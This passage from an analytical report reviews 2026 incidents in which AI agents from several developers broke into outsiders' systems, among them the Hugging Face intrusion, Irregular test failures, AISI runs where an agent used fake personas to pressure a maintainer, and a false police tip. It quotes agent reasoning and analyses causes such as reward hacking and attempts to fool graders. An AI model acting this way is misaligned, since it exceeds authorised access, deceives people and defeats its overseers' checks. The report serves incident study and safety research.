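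The main burden on Hugging Face was the clean-up. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced keys, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also recommended that its users replace their access keys as a precaution. The published accounts don't say how much any of this cost.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Much of what is known about the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who worked under tight restrictions. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data they saw dated from 7 July or later. That left out the events in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

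The agreement listed seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had asked for, on whether the test itself had contributed. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone and how OpenAI had handled it. As a result, the account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. What OpenAI disclosed is fairly credible, because it had little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, but nobody independent has checked what it left out.

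OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They add that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

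The data had gaps too. OpenAI had withdrawn the persistent model, so the investigators could not question it. They estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board for the main week. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. They caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

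Critics have mostly blamed OpenAI for these limits. Kahn quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation this way. Kahn concludes that a regulator should have the power to make companies hand over evidence. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* praises the work but argues that nobody should call it truly independent, because its authors' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

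*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay also on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning and none of the staff's. The lack of staff reasoning matters more for understanding the decision of 27 June, because Wijk and colleagues did publish extracts from the agents' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents.

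The criticism is fair, but the limits affect some conclusions much more than others. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own systems and from logs it recovered from the agents' base, and it did much of this before it knew that OpenAI was involved. The basic facts of the break-in therefore don't depend on OpenAI's cooperation. After the three investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. The public record is weakest on what OpenAI's staff knew and why they let the tests continue.

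### Applying the four tests

The case passes the choice test more clearly than Anthropic's evaluation incidents do. OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack only assigned practice software, and only through one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions made this restriction clear, and that the agents discussed it at length while trying to get around it. In their written reasoning, the agents also recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope.

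Many of the 700 agents joined because other agents asked them to, and no human was directing the group. Dubach rightly points out that people still chose the goal, the tools and the permissions. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack.

The case clearly passes the outsider and publicity tests. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither had the owners of the other accounts. The public learned of the attack on 16 July and of OpenAI's role on 21 July. On these three tests, the case meets the lower threshold.

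Whether the intrusion meets the higher threshold is more debatable. The best argument that it does starts from the agents' level of control. They had administrator-level access at a company that supplies models and data to many others, and keys to dozens of other services. If they had planted harmful code in a popular model, the damage could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

However, the higher threshold concerns actual harm, and the known harm was fairly small. One company had a serious intrusion and an expensive clean-up. A handful of customers and account holders lost some privacy or control. Other users who followed Hugging Face's advice had the inconvenience of replacing their keys. None of this amounts to serious loss, disruption or injury for many outsiders. That judgement could change if someone turns out to have copied and misused the exposed data, but neither company has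 reported any sign of this.

The intrusion is better described as a near miss, because OpenAI's precautions do not explain why the harm stayed small. The agents were looking for information about a test, so they had no use for most of what they could reach. Many of them stopped on 12 July for reasons nobody has explained. Hugging Face's own controls also helped by blocking 84 attempts to access stored keys, according to Dubach. A group of agents with the same access and a different goal could have done far more damage.

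The case is therefore good evidence that a much worse failure is possible. But it came from an unusual evaluation that combined very capable models, reduced safeguards and some impossible tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often to expect one.

Endeavor Intelligence was partly right. Its forecast came true at the lower threshold within four months, and OpenAI's staff did end up reconstructing events they had failed to stop, much as the essay's title suggests. But the essay warned companies about agents in everyday business use, and this failure happened in a laboratory's evaluation. The failure also did not follow from the essay's calculation about small errors. Most of the agents' steps failed, but the attack still succeeded because the agents needed only a few of them to work.

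### First to happen or first to be known

OpenAI has narrowed its claim that the intrusion was new. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind". In its August report, OpenAI called it the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The words "known" and "collective" matter because OpenAI was by then also reporting earlier incidents.

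On 13 May, during a training run, one of OpenAI's agents was looking for a missing file and used a stranger's Hugging Face key that it had found on the internet. On 26 May, other agents found six such keys and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small program there that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

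A Reuters story of 16 September makes the events in May sound more serious. According to CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), researchers who reviewed the activity said the agents had hijacked user accounts and searched the site for vulnerabilities. The account owners had carelessly exposed their keys, but that does not excuse the agents' use of them without permission. The May incidents therefore pass the choice and outsider tests, and they have been public since August. They meet the lower threshold, and they happened about two months before the intrusion that made the news.

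The table compares the main candidates for the first failure.

| Event | Happened | Became public | Main doubt about counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on Replit deletes SaaStr's database | July 2025 | July 2025 | SaaStr may have been the operator |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three intrusions | April 2026 | After 21 July 2026 | The model treated the target as part of its test |
| OpenAI's agents use strangers' Hugging Face keys | May 2026 | August 2026 | Little known harm |
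| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | July 2026 | July 2026 | None of substance |

The July intrusion was the first clear case to become public, unless one treats Replit as the operator in 2025. It was not the first to happen, because at least two companies' agents had already entered outsiders' systems, and there may be earlier cases that nobody has found or disclosed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. That total can't be added to the table because an agent that misbehaves inside its own developer's systems does not meet the lower threshold.

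Some comparisons involve different kinds of incident. On 20 July, before OpenAI came forward, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. That category includes attacks that people ordered, such as the 2025 campaign using Claude. Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a laboratory. The two may be legally similar, but the worm carried out its author's fixed instructions rather than choosing its own steps as an agent does.

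OpenAI's narrower claim, about a collective, is harder to dismiss, because none of the earlier cases in the table is known to have involved hundreds of agents dividing up the work of attacking one company. Wijk and colleagues do mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so communication between agents was not new.

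## How often have agents acted on outsiders' systems without permission?

By early December 2026, published cases included break-ins at roughly a dozen organisations that nobody had told the agents to attack. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All of the break-ins happened while developers or their contractors were testing, training or working with models internally, and none in ordinary use. These cases don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered or how often agents had the opportunity to break in.

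### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and halted its hacking evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a piece of secret data (the flag) from a practice network. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

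In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This was the most serious harm Anthropic identified.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. In the last of the six runs, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

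Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything.

The three models behaved differently once their targets began to look real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic suggested in July that more advanced models might respond better, but warned against concluding much from three cases. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the research model's run, the model usually continued its attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

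The first search also missed a set of runs with internet access, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked them. Anthropic found the gap in August while assembling files for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently. In one of the missed runs, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed.

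The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and the search could have missed one that looked different. The result also doesn't rule out milder cases. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that models had exploited various faults in its sandboxes, though without compromising outside systems.

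The September review raised the total from six runs to seven and moved the earliest known break-in from April to January, about four months before OpenAI's agents used strangers' Hugging Face keys. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September, it revised that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote and that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real. The cases therefore pass the choice test more clearly than they seemed to in July, although the models were still trying to complete their assigned exercise.

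### One testing company, four developers

Irregular also ran tests for other developers. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI disclosed in early August that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular exercise because the site's address matched the fictional target's name. This is so similar to the Opus 4.7 case that both models may have attacked the same company, in which case a simple count of victims would include it twice.

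On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access, CTV News reported. The confirmation followed Mann's story in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. A person familiar with the matter told Mann that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. That would be worse than unauthorised access alone, but the claim rests on one anonymous source.

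Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. Google said the model ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google knew about the cases in July but confirmed them only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. It said it hadn't considered them worth disclosing because the companies had suffered no harm. All three cases meet the lower threshold because Gemini had already entered protected systems when it stopped.

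The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that the incidents stem from the supply chain for evaluations and aren't independent failures by separate models. This fairly explains how the models reached the internet, since none of these break-ins would have happened if Irregular's exercises had been sealed off. But it doesn't explain why one model stopped when it reached a real company and another deleted records there. It also doesn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion, where agents got out by exploiting a flaw, or the cases below, in which Irregular had no known role.

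### Ten runs at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It wanted to measure what the agents could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They ended every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the agents' unsanctioned activity had been going on for about three days.

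The agent, which ran on Mythos 5, had invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers (the volunteers who decide which changes to accept) to approve its code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then waited a few minutes before posting in support from a second fake account, so that the reply would look independent. The maintainer refused the change. AISI says it had never seen agents try to manipulate real people in this way before.

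Press coverage often mentions 17 unsanctioned actions, or a rate of 10 runs in 122. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 came from Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine runs out of 43. The tenth run involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate therefore varied a lot between models:

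- Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%.
- GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, or 3%.
- The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs.

The overall rate of 8% depends mostly on how many of the runs AISI gave to Mythos 5. Even 21% is hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. AISI also set up the task wrongly in some runs, which gave the agent reason to think it could succeed only by going out of bounds, but agents misbehaved in some correctly set up runs too.

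The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that oversteps in one run in ten would complete nine runs without overstepping almost 40% of the time. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers recreated the test in simulation. They found the problems especially prominent in Mythos 5, but got similar results from other developers' models.

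AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The worst known effect was that an agent briefly had access to an isolated environment where a member of the public, suspicious of the code, had run it. On a strict reading, the case does not meet the lower threshold, because no agent got into another organisation's systems. However, AISI concedes that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being vigilant.

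### Agents that had no orders to hack

In all the tests described so far, testers asked a model to break into something. An Australian case shows that an agent can attack outsiders even when nobody has told it to attack a practice target with unclear boundaries.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

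This case easily passes the choice test, since nothing in the task called for a break-in. The harm was slight. The agent also lacked the safeguards typical of public models, so the case doesn't show that a released product would have done the same.

Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, did not learn of the breach for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed an address the agency keeps for tips from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later, so most of the delay was OpenAI's. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after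 OpenAI's email. When the government made the breach public later that month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

During web research tasks in the spring, OpenAI's agents also spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on other people's public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later searched its sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison suspects that the same group of agents, or a similar one, was responsible for both the messages and the activity on Wikimedia's sites. That activity looks more like a nuisance than an intrusion, but the agents did try to gain further access.

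Anthropic described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got round restrictions on data that required a fee or a token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. That seems right for most of them, but exploiting a flaw to run commands on someone else's server is an intrusion even if it does little harm.

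On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police tip form. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about the homicide. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

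The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The criticism was reasonable, since a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person well before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, according to two people who spoke to the New York Times. The applications were incomplete, and the State Department did not process them. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

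### The record in ordinary use

The best-known accidents in ordinary use are two database deletions, one at Jeremy Crane's software company PocketOS and one on Replit. Both mainly hurt the people using the agent. The table separates the main cases by setting.

| Setting | Case | Runs or agents involved | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking evaluation | OpenAI, Hugging Face | About 700 agents | Production systems entered, some private data read |
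| Hacking evaluation | Anthropic, four incidents | 7 runs | Several organisations entered, records deleted at one |
| Hacking evaluation | Google | Unknown | Three companies entered |
| Hacking evaluation | Meta | Unknown | One company entered, its systems reportedly changed |
| Hacking evaluation | AISI | 10 of 122 runs | People deceived, no known damage |
| Other testing or internal work | OpenAI, Medicare portal | 1 agent | Non-public files read |
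| Other testing or internal work | Anthropic, real websites | Unknown | A false police tip and other minor effects |
| Ordinary use | PocketOS | 1 agent | Customers lost a service for 30 hours |
| Ordinary use | Replit | 1 agent | None, unless Replit was the operator |

The PocketOS incident comes closest to a confirmed case of harm to outsiders in ordinary use, but it is very different from an agent attacking a stranger.

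Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. AISI sees "no clear indication" of similar activity outside tests. Both statements fit the public record, but the Medicare case weakens Anthropic's reasoning because a research task was enough to lead to similar behaviour.

The record also depends on where people looked. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own evaluation and training runs, which they store and can read. Anthropic says its 481 million transcripts include evaluations, training environments and the work of its own hacking specialists, but does not mention customers' sessions. A customer whose agent accesses a supplier's server without permission may never examine the log, and has little reason to publish it.

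The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence that released products have not yet caused serious and widespread harm on their own initiative. Customers run enormous numbers of agents, and an agent that shut down a hospital or emptied thousands of bank accounts would be very hard to conceal. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against small intrusions that left the victim's systems working.

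### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

The simplest way to get a rate is to divide the number of bad runs by the number of runs someone checked. This gives very different answers:

| Search | Bad runs | Runs or transcripts checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider review | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

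The rates differ by a factor of more than five million, mostly because AISI and Anthropic counted different kinds of runs. AISI checked a single difficult exercise with open internet access. Many of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came from work in which the agent had no way to reach an outsider's systems and no reason to try. A useful rate would count only runs in which the agent could have reached someone else's systems and had something to gain from doing so, but nobody has published one.

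Incident lists don't solve the problem, because they count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database treats all 19 actions at AISI as one incident, while the OECD's monitor has at least two entries for the Meta case. The summary in *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's systems, but *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that there was no damage. A third entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines Meta's case with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding up these entries would count the Meta break-in three times.

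Developers also mix different kinds of event in their own announcements. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, the first under a new reporting process. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) highlights one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", which isn't in itself an action against an outsider.

*AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was spending $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes of data. "Unauthorised activity" could mean anything from a break-in to unwanted traffic, so these organisations can't simply be added to the dozen. If the figure is right, though, the published cases are a small part of what OpenAI's agents did on other people's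 systems.

Disclosure has been mostly voluntary, and companies have handled it differently. Anthropic searched for incidents and published what it found within a week. Google said nothing publicly for about two months, until a newspaper contacted it. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May, but this became public only in September, when three outside researchers revealed it. Comparisons based on disclosed incidents will therefore make the companies that search hardest and publish most look worst, while a developer that never checks its logs will have nothing to disclose. Compulsory reporting would only partly fix this. As The Next Web points out, a duty to report begins when a company knows about an incident, and Anthropic needed an enormous search to be reasonably sure of four.

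Victims can't be relied on to supply the missing information, because they may not notice an intrusion. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not detected theirs. Services Australia learned of its breach by email, and Wikimedia found the agents' activity only after other reports prompted it to look. An agent that reads some files and leaves the service running gives the owner little reason to investigate.

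The cases are less independent than they look. About nine of the dozen organisations were victims of tests that Irregular ran, and several of the incidents may share a single configuration error. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that models from four developers will attack a real target when a test goes wrong than evidence that tests often go wrong.

The break-ins in this group with published dates all took place between January and July. The rush of disclosures from late July to October began when developers started searching for cases, so it isn't evidence of a sudden outbreak. There may be no dated break-ins after July because developers tightened their tests over the summer. It may also be too early to tell, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case and OpenAI took nearly three to tell Services Australia about the one in June.

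## What makes agents overstep, and do safeguards in ordinary use prevent it?

The first of Endeavor Intelligence's three conditions is high agency, which means an agent chooses its own steps over a long task and has wide access to tools and accounts. High agency makes a break-in possible but doesn't explain why one happens. Even in the UK AI Security Institute's test, which gave agents open internet access and a hacking task, they stayed within bounds in 112 of 122 runs. The developers' investigations point to more specific causes, most of which can also arise in office work.

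### Tasks that an agent cannot do as set

An agent that can't complete a task as set can either report failure or look for another way. Agents often faced this choice in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face intrusion. In each task, the agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

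Wijk and colleagues traced how one such task led to the attack. The agent that started the board had worked out that its program threw away the flaw's output, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. It asked other agents for help, and within hours they found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have had perfect scores without the attack.

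Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a run in January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The agent tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also searched for other machines and broke into one belonging to an outsider.

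Agents also spend longest on the tasks they can't solve, so OpenAI's figures don't fully separate the effect of a task being impossible from the effect of spending longer on it. Still, tasks in ordinary work often turn out to be impossible, because files go missing and websites go down. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal did so after failing to get some health data elsewhere, though it hadn't been given a hacking task.

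### Persistence and reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Models can learn it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even when that behaviour is cheating.

OpenAI found that it had rewarded agents for overstepping while training the models that attacked Hugging Face. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, copied the answer and received a reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, which the site's interface didn't allow. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the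 machine and changed the time, and it was rewarded too. This sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the persistent model that led the attack.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence that reward hacking is a cause. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own flawed training environments, in which models either had cheated or could have. It then tested that model and eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model that had learned to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, and the other eight never attacked. But one of the eight was Mythos 5, which had already attacked outsiders on the real internet, so the absence of attacks in this simulation is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

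The problem also affects other developers. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) mentions that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an internet connection it wasn't meant to have to look up answers on GitHub instead of solving its assigned challenge.

Persistence makes reward hacking more dangerous because an agent that keeps trying eventually runs out of permitted methods. OpenAI's models rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks, and they became more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. In April, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview showed some willingness to misbehave to finish difficult tasks.

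Developers could train agents to give up more readily, but customers like persistence. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It gave the first some impossible tasks, on which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. It trained the second without these tasks and also penalised it for asking the user unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second because its staff found it much more usable and there were weak signs that the impossible tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

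### Mistaking real systems for part of a test

Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments with fake websites and companies, so a model that reaches a real website during a test may assume it is fake too. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions encouraged this mistake by telling the models they had no internet access.

However, Mythos 5 seems to have made the mistake partly because it interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Anthropic replayed the run from several points and changed the evidence in front of the model. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise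 that the system was real.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In replays, it said yes 89% of the time when Anthropic asked whether the company it was attacking was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission. Anthropic then added different information to the replays to test which of these beliefs mattered.

| Information added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's site |
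|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a clear prohibition stopped the attack. This suggests that telling the agent what it must leave alone is a simple precaution. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second may turn out to be false. The precaution isn't enough for every model. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about what they could attack and spent a lot of effort getting round them.

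### Wide permissions and shared keys

OpenAI gave many of its research agents the same key to its package server so that they could install software. With this key alone, the agents began leaving notes for each other. According to OpenAI, an agent then used the key in June to gain administrator rights. It obtained a genuine token for renewing its access and sent this to the server with a forged administrator's pass. The server should have rejected the forgery because its signature was invalid, but a flaw made it issue a valid administrator's pass instead.

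Wide permissions let an agent go further when it oversteps and make its mistakes more serious, though they don't give it a reason to overstep. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told TechTarget that a mistake can do significantly more damage once an agent has access to data, tools, identities and outside systems. Wide permissions are also the cause that has most clearly done harm in ordinary use. The agent at PocketOS didn't have to hack anything, because its access already allowed the deletion.

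### What other agents add

The timing of the attack on Hugging Face suggests that the agents also influenced each other. Wijk and colleagues report that about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part until one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose rapidly to over 90%.

The investigators had an AI classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these figures carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined for reasons of their own and mainly found a method and an excuse on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then continued: "However task impossible,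 peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents also took risks for the group that made no sense for their own tasks. For example, agents running out of time volunteered to crash their own target programs so that others could learn from the result. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks they carried this habit over to the message board.

Agents on the board occasionally restrained each other too. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But no agent tried to alert a human. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered it, and those that decided against it typically thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it.

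### Human error or model behaviour?

In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mostly on operational failure rather than alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developers and users don't want. Many security specialists also emphasised human mistakes. Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that they thought the main lesson was for organisations to improve their operational controls.

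The people involved made many mistakes. Anthropic and its testing partner left an internet connection open and afterwards mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts. OpenAI set impossible tasks, gave many agents the same key and let a test continue after an alert.

But these mistakes don't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising in all four of its runs that its target was real. Nor do they explain the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and its models' alignment. In its August risk report, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

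Both explanations can be true, because the event may have needed both causes. Opus 4.7 would never have reached the real company if the internet connection had been closed, and it would have done much less harm if it had stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic's experiments show that the instructions and the model each affect how often agents overstep. In the replays above, changing the instructions while keeping the same model cut the rate of attack from 69% to zero. Another experiment put different models through roughly the same scenario, a simulated hacking exercise that a model could complete only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. The absolute rates are probably too high, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the gap between the models is large.

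The dispute matters for the forecast because an open connection in one company's tests is a local fault that someone can fix in an afternoon, whereas a model's tendency to go out of bounds is present wherever the model is used, including in customer products.

### Would the safeguards on released products have worked?

The worst cases all came from evaluations in which developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. This is a serious reason to doubt that these cases predict how released products will behave, and the developers have some evidence for it.

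After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems it should leave alone. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of its released products. OpenAI also tried its "auto-review" feature on some of the runs from the attack. This feature uses a second model to check risky actions before they happen, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

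These results are encouraging, but OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and "can fall" suggests that the drop isn't always so large. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a 100-fold fall could be from 1% of runs to 0.01%, or from 50% to 0.5%, which would still be worrying in a product.

Anthropic stated in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. In September it published tests of several safeguards on its three main cases, and the results were more mixed:

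| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
| Auto mode, which checks each action in advance | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Would have caught it | Would have caught it |

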